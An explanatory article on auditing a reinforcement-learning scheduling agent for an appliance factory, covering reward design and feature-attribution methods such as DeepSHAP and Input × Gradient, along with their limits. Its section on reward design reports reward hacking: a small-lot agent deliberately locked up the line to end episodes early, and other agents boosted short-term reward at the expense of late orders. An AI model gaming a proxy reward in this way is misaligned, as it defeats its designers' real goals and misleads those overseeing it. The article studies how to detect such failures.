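# Checking whether a learned production agent follows its designers' objectives

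## What does it mean for a production agent to follow its designers' objectives?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. In manufacturing, researchers apply it to production scheduling, which means deciding what to build and in which order. A production agent follows its designers' objectives to the degree that its decisions serve their goals with the priorities they intended. This degree is the agent's objective alignment. It can't be observed directly in the agent because the decision rule is usually stored in a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that aren't labeled with goals such as "avoid delays".

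One way to check is to compute how strongly each input pushed the agent towards or away from a decision, then compare the result with expectations based on production experts' knowledge and the reward formula. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) tries this on an agent for a German appliance factory.

### The factory and its agent

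Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling*, developed the agent for a production line at the appliance maker Miele. A single pre-assembly station builds eight types of semi-finished product and puts them into a buffer of limited size. Four final-assembly stations take products from the buffer, each following its own schedule, which the agent cannot change. If the next product a station needs is not in the buffer, the station sits idle until it arrives. Switching the pre-assembly station from one type to another can require setup effort, and the amount depends on which type follows which. Processing times do not vary. The agent decides only the order in which the pre-assembly station builds its lots.

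To make this a learning problem, the designers wrote it as a Markov decision process, a formal description made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

The state is what the agent sees before each decision, here a list of numbers, or features. Four of them describe each product type:

- the demand for the next 24 hours, after subtracting what the buffer already holds
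- the demand for the rest of the planning period, again net of stock
- how long the stock will last if the station builds no more of this type
- whether this was the last type the station built

Another feature gives the fill level of the whole buffer. The agent has eight actions, one per product type, and each sends a lot of 50 units into production. An action mask blocks any type that final assembly no longer needs before the period ends. The transition probabilities describe how the state changes after an action. In training, a simulation of the line determines these changes.

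After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the learned rule that maps each state to an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, for example, a penalty a hundred decisions away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same penalty now. Discounting matters for alignment because a policy can appear to ignore a distant penalty only because the return gives that penalty little weight.

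### From stated objectives to a reward formula

The designers stated two objectives, in order of priority: minimise idle time in final assembly, then minimise setup effort in pre-assembly. These conflict because long runs of one type reduce changeovers, but the stock of the other seven types runs down meanwhile.

An obvious reward would subtract idle time and setup effort directly. Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024), in *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, explain why the designers chose something else. A poor choice of lot leads to idle time only after a delay, with other decisions in between, and the learning algorithm then struggles to trace the loss to its cause. So they replaced idle time with two warning signs that are visible at once:

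r = r_crit + r_mgn − α_se · q(τ, τ′)

The first term, r_crit, penalizes criticality. The second, r_mgn, penalizes having less than 30 minutes' stock of a type. Both take negative values. In the third term, q is the setup effort of changing from type τ to type τ′, and α_se is the weight the designers put on it.

Criticality is a product's net demand for the next 24 hours divided by how long its stock will last, so it rises when demand grows or stock runs short. In one decision that Fischer and colleagues tabulate, product 8 had a demand of 0.191 and a stock duration of 0.174, both apparently on a normalised scale, so its criticality was 1.10. Product 5, which the station had just been building, had no net demand and therefore a criticality of zero. The agent switched to product 8. In the next two entries, product 8's criticality falls to 0.875 and then 0.716 because its stock lasts longer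 and less demand remains. The agent receives the numerator and denominator as separate features, but not criticality itself, and Fischer and colleagues assume that the network learned the ratio.

Idle time affected training, although it was not part of the formula. The agent trained in three stages of increasing difficulty, moving to the next stage once idle time averaged less than 100 seconds per episode (one simulated run through the planning period) over the last 100 episodes. The weight on setup effort was zero in the first two stages, so the formula penalized changeovers only in the third.

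### Four links between the objectives and an explanation

The designers' stated objectives are turned into a reward function, which is used to train a policy. The policy's decisions are then recorded and explained, for example with a chart of feature scores. Any of these four steps can go wrong even if the other three are done correctly.

In this factory, the reward stopped reflecting the objectives when Müller and colleagues tried lots of 10 units instead of 50. The agent first learned to keep idle time low. After the setup penalty was introduced, it began to fill the buffer with products that final assembly did not need, until the line locked up and the episode ended early. A shorter episode collects fewer penalties, so the return went up. None of the ten training runs at this lot size produced a plan free of idle time. The researchers then designed two gentler training sequences to prevent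 this behavior, but it still occurred in nine of ten runs with one and four of ten with the other.

This failure is known as reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is very strong. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant, so designers can't expect a proxy for idle time to be unhackable.

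A weaker standard is more useful in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions produced by some base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps that definition. The small-lot agent seems to meet this definition of reward hacking if its earlier policy serves as the base. Criticality indicated idle time fairly well while the agent ran the line normally, but stopped doing so when the agent found a way to shut the line down.

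Even if the formula were perfect, training might not produce the policy that scores best on it. With lots of 20 units, Müller and colleagues trained ten agents on the same formula, and all ten could generate a plan without idle time. The setup effort in those plans ranged from 147 to 239, and the return from −429 to −293. Some of that spread presumably reflects differences in skill, but the researchers also found that agents with lots of 20 to 40 units tended to reach lower setup effort and worse returns than agents with lots of 50 to 70. They explain this by the small-lot agents' greater tolerance for high criticality. With smaller lots, an agent changes type more often when the third stage begins, so the setup penalty dominates early on and pulls the policy towards avoiding it. The balance between the two goals in the finished policy therefore depended on the course of training as well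 as on α_se.

Recorded decisions can give a false picture of the policy that produced them. Fischer and colleagues analysed a record of 103 decisions on synthetic data, in which the agent built only products 1, 5, 7 and 8. An observer might credit the agent with good judgement for never building a product type that is no longer needed, but the action mask rules out that choice regardless of the policy. Selecting among plans can mislead in a similar way. In the batch-size study, the researchers drew 20 plans from each agent and kept the one with the lowest setup effort at the smallest idle time, which is exactly the designers' ranking. Anyone who sees only that plan may attribute to the agent a priority that the researchers applied afterwards.

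The last link is between the agent's decisions and their explanation. Fischer and colleagues could not use the original network with their explanation software, so they rebuilt it and copied the weights over. In five cases the rebuilt network predicted a different action from the original, so the feature scores for those cases explain a choice that the factory's agent did not make. Fischer and colleagues did not measure fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the policy computes.

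### Why a match with the reward is not yet a match with the objective

Fischer and colleagues derived their expectations from production knowledge and the two parts of the reward. The agent should favour a product with high net demand or short stock, and one it has just built. The feature scores mostly matched these expectations, which supports the claim that the policy responds to criticality and setup effort. The match does not show that the policy keeps idle time down, because criticality is only a proxy for idle time.

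Building the most critical product first can still leave final assembly idle, as an invented example shows. Suppose final assembly needs 10 more units of product A and 300 of product B within 24 hours, and the stock of A will last 40 minutes and the stock of B five hours. A then has a criticality of 15 units per hour, and B has 60. Suppose also that each lot takes 25 minutes and, as in this factory, reaches the buffer only when it is complete. A policy that always builds the most critical type starts with B, so the lot of A arrives after 50 minutes, when a final-assembly station has already been idle for ten. Starting with A would have caused no idle time. The 30-minute penalty does not help when the policy chooses the first lot, because A still has 40 minutes of stock.

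A well-trained agent may avoid this mistake, since the return also includes later penalties and A's criticality climbs steeply as its stock runs out. But the check would find it hard to tell the two policies apart, because both would produce much the same pattern of scores, with high demand and low stock pushing towards building a product.

Measuring idle time directly can settle the matter, and this has been done for this agent. In Müller and colleagues' tests with lots of 50 units, all ten training runs produced a plan with no idle time on a data set the team had chosen for its difficulty. These simulation results are good evidence that the proxy worked under those conditions, evidence that feature scores could not have provided.

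### One priority in three versions

Even a perfect measurement needs a standard for comparison, and the published case defines its standard loosely. Fischer and colleagues describe the priority between the two objectives in three different ways. Their description of the scheduling problem uses a "lexicographical order", in which a plan with less idle time is always better and setup effort only decides between plans with equal idle time. In the reward function, setup effort is "weighted by a factor", so enough saved changeovers can outweigh some criticality. When they interpret the recorded decisions, they write that both objectives "have to be balanced out", with idle times "slightly prioritized".

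Some decisions are right under one of these versions and wrong under another. Suppose the agent accepts 20 seconds of idle time to avoid an expensive changeover. This is a fault under the strict order, but it may be correct under a weighted sum, depending on the weight. If idle time is only "slightly" more important, nobody can tell whether the decision is correct, because "slightly" doesn't specify how much idle time is acceptable to avoid a changeover. An agent could therefore pass or fail on the same evidence, depending on which version the examiner had in mind.

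Designers who want a strict order may still train the agent on a weighted sum, because it is easy to train on and a large enough penalty on criticality can come close to a strict order over the situations that actually occur. In that case, a check of objective alignment has to use the strict order. The check needs one definite statement of the objective, fixed before anyone looks at the scores. For this factory, the statement could be that the agent never accepts avoidable idle time to save setup effort. If the company would accept a few seconds of waiting in exchange for an easier changeover, it should say so and specify the rate.

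### Why good average results do not settle the question

Judging the agent by its results would be simpler, but we would learn less about how it weighs its goals. Müller and colleagues report that the agent had a significant advantage over a genetic algorithm, an optimisation method that improves a population of schedules by recombining and altering them. For a company deciding whether to use the system, that advantage may be the most important fact about it.

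Averages hide rare failures. In the batch-size study, training counted as complete when idle time averaged under 15 seconds per episode over 100 episodes. An agent with no idle time in 99 episodes and 1,400 seconds in the other would average 14 seconds and pass. If the failing episode shares a feature with future weeks, such as an unusual mix of products, the average hides a failure the company needed to know about.

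Production agents have learned to earn reward in ways that conflict with their designers' objectives. *Reinforcement Learning in Production Planning and Control* (Farwick and Schwede, 2025) reviews 20 papers on order release and scheduling and recounts a case from Altenmüller and colleagues in which an agent learned to finish as many early jobs as possible. Its overall reward was high, but a few later orders were extremely delayed. A manager looking only at total reward would have approved of this agent. In another case it reviews, agents consistently favoured one of two product types because doing so brought more frequent short-term rewards, even though it made use of the system less balanced.

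An agent can also get good results without its priorities being tested. In a week with ample stock, it can run long batches and keep every final-assembly station supplied, so an agent that puts reducing idle time first may produce the same plan as one that puts reducing setup effort first. An examiner can tell which goal comes first only from decisions where the agent has to sacrifice one for the other. Fischer and colleagues place these decisions in roughly the first 60 of their recorded week. After that, final assembly slows down and the agent fills the buffer with products for later use, so the remaining decisions count toward the average but give little evidence of how the agent ranks its goals.

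## What does a feature-importance score say about a decision?

An agent's good results don't show what it prioritizes, so Fischer and colleagues examined the inputs behind each decision using two feature-attribution methods, DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient. Both methods give every feature a score, but the scores measure different quantities because each method compares the decision with a different alternative. A planner who sees the two charts side by side could easily miss this difference, and many misreadings come from forgetting what the alternative was.

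### Sharing credit for a joint result

DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Imagine the players joining one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the joint payoff rises when that player joins. This usually depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining:

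φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

Here v(C) is the payoff that a group C achieves on its own. Only the set of players ahead of i matters, not their order, so with n players the same average is a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the players in C come before i.

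*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a motion together, but none can alone. Whatever order the parties join in, the second one turns defeat into victory. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, or a third of the voting power, even though party C holds only 2 per cent of the seats.

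Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole payoff (efficiency). Players who always contribute equally must receive equal shares (symmetry). If two games are combined in a weighted sum, the shares must combine in the same way (linearity). It follows that a player who never contributes anything receives nothing. This proof is the main argument for using Shapley values to explain AI systems. But the conditions only govern how to divide v, not what v should be. Voting rules determine v in a parliament, but someone has to choose it for a neural network.

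### From players to features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats the features of one input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For a scheduling agent, the output might be the score that the network gives to "build product 8". A network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so v(C) is the expected output when only the features in C are known. When no features are known, this expected output is called the base value. The base value plus the SHAP values of all features equals the model's output for that decision.

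When features interact, the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they are revealed. The factory agent probably relies on criticality, which is the ratio of demand to stock duration. In the decision to build product 8, demand is 0.191 and stock duration is 0.174, so criticality is 1.10. In an invented comparison state, the values are 0.1 and 0.4, so criticality is 0.25. Starting from the invented state, revealing demand first adds 0.23, and stock duration then adds 0.62. If stock duration is revealed first, it adds 0.32, and demand then adds 0.52. Averaged over both orders, demand adds 0.38 and stock duration adds 0.47, which together make up the rise of 0.85.

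An exact calculation requires v for every subset of features. The factory agent has 33 features, so a single decision involves 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the exponential growth in the number of subsets as the reason for estimating both v and the sum over subsets when there are many features.

DeepSHAP is a fast approximation for neural networks. It builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation for the decision with its activation for a reference input. Starting at the output, it shares out the difference layer by layer until it reaches the features. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) sets out the step for a single neuron h, known as the Rescale rule:

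φ(xᵢ) = wᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · φ(h) / (h − h_r)

wᵢ is the weight on feature i, and rᵢ is that feature's reference value. The fraction is the credit already given to the neuron divided by the change in the neuron's value.

An invented neuron shows how the rule's scores can differ from the exact Shapley values. Its output is max(0, 2p + q − 1), and both inputs are 1 in the decision and 0 in the reference. The sum inside the bracket rises by 3, from −1 to 2, but the output rises by only 2, so the rule credits each input with two thirds of its weighted change. This gives 1.33 to p and 0.67 to q. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because q raises the output only when p is 1. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the sum of the scores would not reveal the error.

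The scores also depend on the reference input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that one should compute scores separately for each of many reference inputs and then average them. Averaging the inputs first and using the result as a single reference gives wrong scores for non-linear models.

### Two correct scores with opposite signs

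Input × Gradient is a simpler method that scores a feature as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, the feature's current value multiplied by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly.

Suppose that an agent scores one product by the formula

Score = 2 · demand − 3 · buffer + 1 · last product

where "buffer" is the stock of this product and "last product" is 1 if the station has just built it and 0 otherwise. In the decision to be explained, the three values are 0.4, 0.2 and 1. Their averages over a set of background states are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The product scores 1.2 now and −1.0 on average, so SHAP has 2.2 to share out.

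The calculation starts from the average state and puts in the decision's values one at a time. Demand raises the score from −1.0 to −0.4, the buffer raises it to 0.5, and the last product raises it to 1.2. Because the formula has no interactions, each value changes the score by the same amount in any order, so these changes are the exact Shapley values. For Input × Gradient, the derivatives are the formula's coefficients.

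| Feature | Coefficient | This decision | Background average | Shapley value | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Buffer | −3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −3 × −0.3 = 0.9 | −3 × 0.2 = −0.6 |
| Last product | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 1 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Sum | | | | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The buffer counts in favour of building the product in one column and against it in the other, and both are correct. In this formula, more stock means a lower score. The product's stock of 0.2 is lower than usual, so it raises the score by 0.9 compared with an average state, but it lowers the score by 0.6 compared with an empty buffer. Someone who expects low stock to push the agent towards building would see the first method confirm this and the second contradict it, even though the agent behaves exactly as expected.

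For a linear formula like this one, Input × Gradient equals SHAP with a background of zeros. Even this reading fails for non-linear functions. For the criticality of product 8, Input × Gradient gives +1.10 to demand and −1.10 to stock duration. The two scores cancel although criticality was high, and the short stock duration that made the product urgent appears to count against building it. The method also gives zero to any feature whose value is zero, so if a product had run out of stock, its stock would score zero however sharply the policy reacts to shortages.

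### What can change the scores when the policy does not

SHAP values depend on the background as well as on the policy. If the average stock in the background were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the buffer's Shapley value in the worked example would be −0.3 instead of 0.9. Removing the background doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that always returns the same non-zero number. No feature affects the output, so every feature should get a score of zero, but scores that must add up to the output can't all be zero.

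The choice of background therefore determines what the scores explain. Chen and colleagues explain a network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with the general population, his age and sex matter most. When he is compared with other older men, his sex no longer matters, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more. In a factory, using a whole week as background shows why a decision differs from a typical one that week, whereas using only the busy hours shows why it differs from other decisions made under pressure. The second comparison is probably more useful to an examiner interested in conflicts between goals.

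A feature's score can also depend on how the designers encode the feature. If free space, defined as 1 minus the stock, replaces the stock in the worked example, the formula becomes 2 · demand + 3 · space + last product − 3, and the agent behaves exactly as before. Input × Gradient now gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 instead of −0.6, while the Shapley value stays at 0.9. Changing only the unit, for example from pieces to pallets, would affect neither score, but normalising a feature often also shifts its zero point, which can change the Input × Gradient score.

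A feature's importance also depends on which output is being explained. A policy network commonly computes a score for each action and converts these to probabilities. A feature that raises every action's score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so it has no effect on the choice. It still gets a large attribution if the explanation covers only the chosen action's score.

Correlated features are harder to deal with because SHAP has to fill in the unknown features. The marginal approach takes their values from the background without regard to the known features, which can produce impossible inputs. For example, if "the station has just built product 8" is combined with a background state in which it had just built product 5, the network receives a state with two last products. No such state occurred in training, so the network's output for it may mean little.

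The conditional approach fills in unknown features only from states that agree with the known ones. This avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. Beechey and colleagues mention a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are correlated, the second gets a non-zero score because knowing it helps predict the output. They still prefer the conditional approach because, they argue, nobody can interpret a policy's response to a state that cannot exist. For finding faults, the marginal approach seems more suitable in principle, since the examiner wants to know which features the policy uses, not which ones correlate with them. But it needs a background that produces as few impossible combinations as possible.

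### When attributions do no better than guessing

Planners often want to know what the agent would do if something changed, such as whether it would be more likely to choose product 8 if the stock fell even lower. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP, someone who sees only the scores may be unable to answer such questions any better than by guessing. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average background output. Linear means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get by itself.

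A feature's attribution does not show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower a policy's score. In an invented example with stock as the only feature, two policies both give building a product a score of 0 in the background state, where its stock is 0, and 1 in the present state, where its stock is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in score, so it is 1 for both policies. But the first policy's score may still be rising at 0.5, while the second's peaked at a stock of 0.3 and is falling by 0.5. A little more stock would then raise the first policy's score and lower the second's.

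The theorem puts this in the language of statistical tests. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behavior that is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. For any test based only on the attributions, in the worst case over possible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves this, with both at 0.5. The result holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the background must include values further away. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near the present state with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions do identify the model's behavior. In the factory, demand and stock duration can meet the first condition, but a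 yes-or-no feature such as the last product does not.

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For simple one-variable models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable background, a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong sign for the local direction of change in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. They tested whether attribution methods could identify the direction in which a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Methods that use only the neighbourhood of the decision, such as the plain gradient, did much better on some of the five tabular data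 sets, but not on the three image data sets. The tabular results are the relevant ones for a factory agent whose input is 33 numbers.

SHAP values are still correct despite this. In the worked example, it is true that the low stock raised the score by 0.9 compared with the average state. But it may not follow that a little more stock would lower the score, which is what a domain expert will often take the value to mean.

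Later work has mostly added further limits on feature-importance scores rather than overturning the theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for assuming complex functions, and proves that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The criticism is a little unfair, given the one-variable models above. The paper also proves a more useful, positive result for scores given to groups of features. For the factory, this suggests scoring a product's demand and stock duration together, since the designers care about the ratio of the two.

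*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how retraining affects feature-importance rankings. If two features are so alike that equally good models can rely on either, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, remain stable across training runs and put every feature in order. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. It also wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both, so its broader claims need an independent check. Its basic point is easy to accept, however, because if one trained agent relies on demand and another on stock to reach the same decisions, accurate explanations of the two have to differ. A company that retrains its agent every few months should therefore expect its feature-importance charts to change even when its production schedules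 do not.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly by changing the feature, running the model again and comparing the outputs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Provided the output cannot change faster than the feature, about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to detect such a sensitivity with over 90 per cent probability and no false positives. This takes little computation for a small policy network. But the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the examiner still needs a specific question to test.

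### Explaining an action, a prediction or a result

An agent acts over time, so a feature-importance score could explain more than one quantity. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three: the agent's behavior, which is the probability that it takes an action; the outcome, which is the return its policy achieves; and the prediction, which is an estimate of that return by the agent or an observer.

They illustrate this with a vehicle that reads road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction it turns right, although the left route is just as short. At the second it must turn left to stay on the map. Suppose the vehicle follows the direction on the sign and turns at random when it cannot see the direction. At the first junction the direction gets a behavior score of 0.5, because it raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. Its outcome score is zero, since both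 turns lead to a return of 8. At the second junction a random turn would earn an average return of 4 instead of 9, so the direction gets an outcome score of 5.

An observer who does not know where the vehicle is expects a return of 8.5, the average over the two junctions. Either item on the sign is enough to identify the junction, so direction and distance each get a prediction score of −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. Distance gets a score because it helps to predict the return, even though the vehicle never uses it.

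The contrast is starker in noughts and crosses, where an agent that plays perfectly always draws against a perfect opponent. Every prediction score is therefore zero, even for the two squares with which the opponent is threatening to win. Those squares get the highest outcome scores, because the agent would lose if it ignored them. This framework grew out of a 2023 conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. The paper had already warned that Shapley values of a value function, the part of an agent that estimates future return, explain the function's predictions and not the agent's performance.

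Fischer and colleagues explained the agent's behavior, specifically why the network chose a particular product. Whether the agent keeps final assembly supplied is a question about outcomes, and an outcome score for the stock of product 8 would come closer to answering it. To compute that score, one would hide the stock level from the agent at one decision, let it act with full information everywhere else, and measure how much its return falls. Beechey and colleagues define outcomes as expected return but say that the framework can extend to others, so one could presumably measure seconds of idle time instead, which would also avoid relying on the proxy in the reward formula.

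Each score requires many simulated runs, so the method takes a lot of computation. The largest of Beechey and colleagues' main examples, Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which they describe as the feasible limit of exact calculation. The factory agent has twice as many features, most of them continuous. The calculation must also account for blocked actions. An agent with partial information acts as it would on average in similar states, and this average may include products that the action mask currently rules out. Beechey and colleagues set the probability of unavailable actions to zero and rescale the rest.

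### How well attributions fit the agents they explain

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced an agent's decision. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. After testing such explanations by altering the situation in Atari games, they concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring what an agent might be doing than for explaining it. For example, a map can suggest that an agent tracks the ball, but testing this requires moving the ball and checking whether the agent responds.

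Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly suit feature attributions in static supervised learning, where a model makes isolated predictions, and do not carry over directly to agents. They instead extract logical rules from an agent's recorded behavior, so they can measure how well the rules match what the agent did and see which features the rules use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Feature scores for one scheduling decision explain a single action, so an examiner who wants to draw conclusions about the policy has to justify that generalization separately.

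Some tests from supervised learning would still be useful for a factory agent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes two tests, along with a reporting checklist that covers the explained output, the features, the background and the calculation method. One test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and recomputes the scores. If the scores hardly change, they cannot depend much on what the model learned. The other applies small random disturbances to the input and measures infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change. In a credit-risk example, the checklist reports an infidelity of 0.012 and a correlation of 0.71 between two features, which it notes makes the scores understate their joint effect. A factory could apply both tests to its policy network, as long as the disturbances produce states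 that can occur.

Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP and three other kinds of attribution with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. Agreement among the methods did not track agreement with those effects. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model is very different from a scheduling agent. But DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient both work backwards through the same network, so they could easily share an error. They can also disagree when neither is wrong, as the buffer in the worked example shows.

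In the same experiments, scores for individual cases contained information about the direction of an effect, but averaging destroyed it. In the worked example, for example, the mean of the buffer's Shapley values over all background states is exactly zero, because states with more stock than average cancel those with less. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation but discards the sign, and most expectations about demand and stock are about the sign.

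### The influence of an input is not the weight of a goal

Even exact scores with a well-chosen background divide a decision among inputs rather than among the designers' goals, and inputs and goals do not correspond one to one. In the factory, avoiding idle time involves both demand and stock duration. Stock also affects the goal of saving setup effort, because a well-filled buffer lets the station keep building one type instead of switching. A high score for stock could therefore reflect either goal or both.

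The size of a score does not measure priority either. In the worked example, the last product contributes 0.7 of a total of 2.2, or 32 per cent, which a manager might misread as the agent giving setup effort about a third of the weight. If the background instead comes from a week of long production runs, in which the station had just built this product in 90 per cent of the states, and the other averages are unchanged, the contribution falls to 0.1 of a total of 1.6, or 6 per cent. The formula and its coefficients are the same, so the agent would make the same choices. The weight of a goal is a rate of exchange, such as how many seconds of idle time the agent accepts to save one unit of setup effort, and neither percentage estimates that rate.

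## How are domain expectations turned into a test, and what did the factory case find?

Feature scores describe an agent's inputs rather than its goals, so an examiner has to connect the two. Fischer and colleagues do this with domain hypotheses, which predict how an agent with the intended goals should respond to each input. For example, an agent that keeps final assembly supplied should lean towards a product when that product's stock runs low. The examiner can then check whether the scores match the prediction. The researchers had in mind Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 complaint that many explanations of neural networks rest on a picture or a few examples, and that nobody tests them against a hypothesis that could turn out false.

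### From inputs to objectives

The hypotheses also connect the explanation to the agent's goals. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) sort explanations by how much of an agent's purpose they cover. A zero-order explanation covers only how an input led to an output, as in "the agent chose product 8 because its stock was low". A first-order explanation adds the objective, as in "the agent chose product 8 to keep final assembly from waiting". A second-order explanation refers to what the agent predicts others intend to do, and an Nth-order explanation to what the agent believes others expect of it. A meta-explanation describes how the explanation itself was produced. According to Dazeley and colleagues, most research stops at zero-order explanations.

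They consider reinforcement learning a good place to go further. An agent maximises a reward that stands for a goal, so we can ask which goal a decision served, whereas an image classifier only has to get the right answer. The question becomes pressing when an agent has several objectives, because observers can't tell which one is currently guiding it. Their example is a robot that should tidy a room efficiently and avoid damaging anything delicate. Each action also helps bring about the next state, so an explanation can follow the chain from an action to the result it was supposed to achieve.

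Fischer and colleagues apply this scheme to the factory. The agent receives the state, the features determine which of the two objectives takes priority, and the agent acts on that objective, which leads to an outcome. The feature scores cover only the path from the state to the action. People use the reward function and their knowledge of production to infer the objective in between. The researchers reflect this distinction in their terminology, using "explanation" for the output of a method such as DeepSHAP and "interpretation" for the meaning that people attach to it.

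The evidence is therefore still zero-order, and the first-order part comes from the hypothesis. This is still better than an unexplained chart, because a hypothesis commits the examiner to particular signs. But the scores explain decisions one at a time, so the workflow leaves out the chain of consequences, which was Dazeley and colleagues' other reason for choosing reinforcement learning.

### The workflow

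Fischer and colleagues adapt a procedure by Tchuente and colleagues for explaining AI in business. The original starts with a business question, proceeds through data collection and modelling, and ends with explanations that domain experts validate. Fischer and colleagues add steps for obtaining the policy, writing hypotheses and dealing with disagreement.

The examiner first obtains the policy or the closest available substitute. If the original network works with the explanation software, the examiner can use it as it is. If it does not, as in the factory case, the examiner can copy the trained weights into a rebuilt network. An examiner who knows the network's structure but does not have the weights can build a new network of the same shape and explain that. An examiner who has only a record of decisions can train a different kind of model, such as a random forest (a collection of decision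 trees), to imitate the agent.

The researchers concede that the last two options lose information, because the agent used a different model. This loss is serious when checking objective alignment, because a substitute can reproduce the recorded choices while relying on other features, particularly where stock and demand move together. The examiner would then be testing the substitute's priorities rather than the agent's.

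The next step is to form hypotheses. The reward function and expert knowledge indicate what should matter to the agent. Descriptive statistics, such as how often the agent built each product and how full the buffer was, show which situations the record contains. The researchers wrote their hypotheses before interpreting the scores but after looking at the decisions, so the predictions are only partly independent of the scores.

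Then the examiner selects explanation methods, ideally more than one. The researchers chose DeepSHAP mainly for its charts and Input × Gradient because it produces numbers for a table. They left out counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would have changed the decision, because they thought their audience of production planners wanted a simple account of why the agent had made a plan. That choice may be right for planners, but it weakens an audit considerably, since changing an input and rerunning the network, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, would test a prediction directly.

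The examiner then compares the scores with the hypotheses and carries out what the researchers call a validity check, with three possible outcomes:

- The scores agree with the hypotheses. Planners and managers then receive the hypotheses in plain language as the explanation, instead of dozens of charts.
- The scores agree in part. The examiner goes back to the descriptive statistics and to expert knowledge. If these support the scores, the hypothesis probably missed something, and the examiner rewrites it and tests it again, preferably on new data.
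- The scores contradict both the hypotheses and expert knowledge. The examiner checks whether the explanation method suits the case and tries another one. If the contradiction persists, the fault may lie in the agent, and the developers need to investigate.

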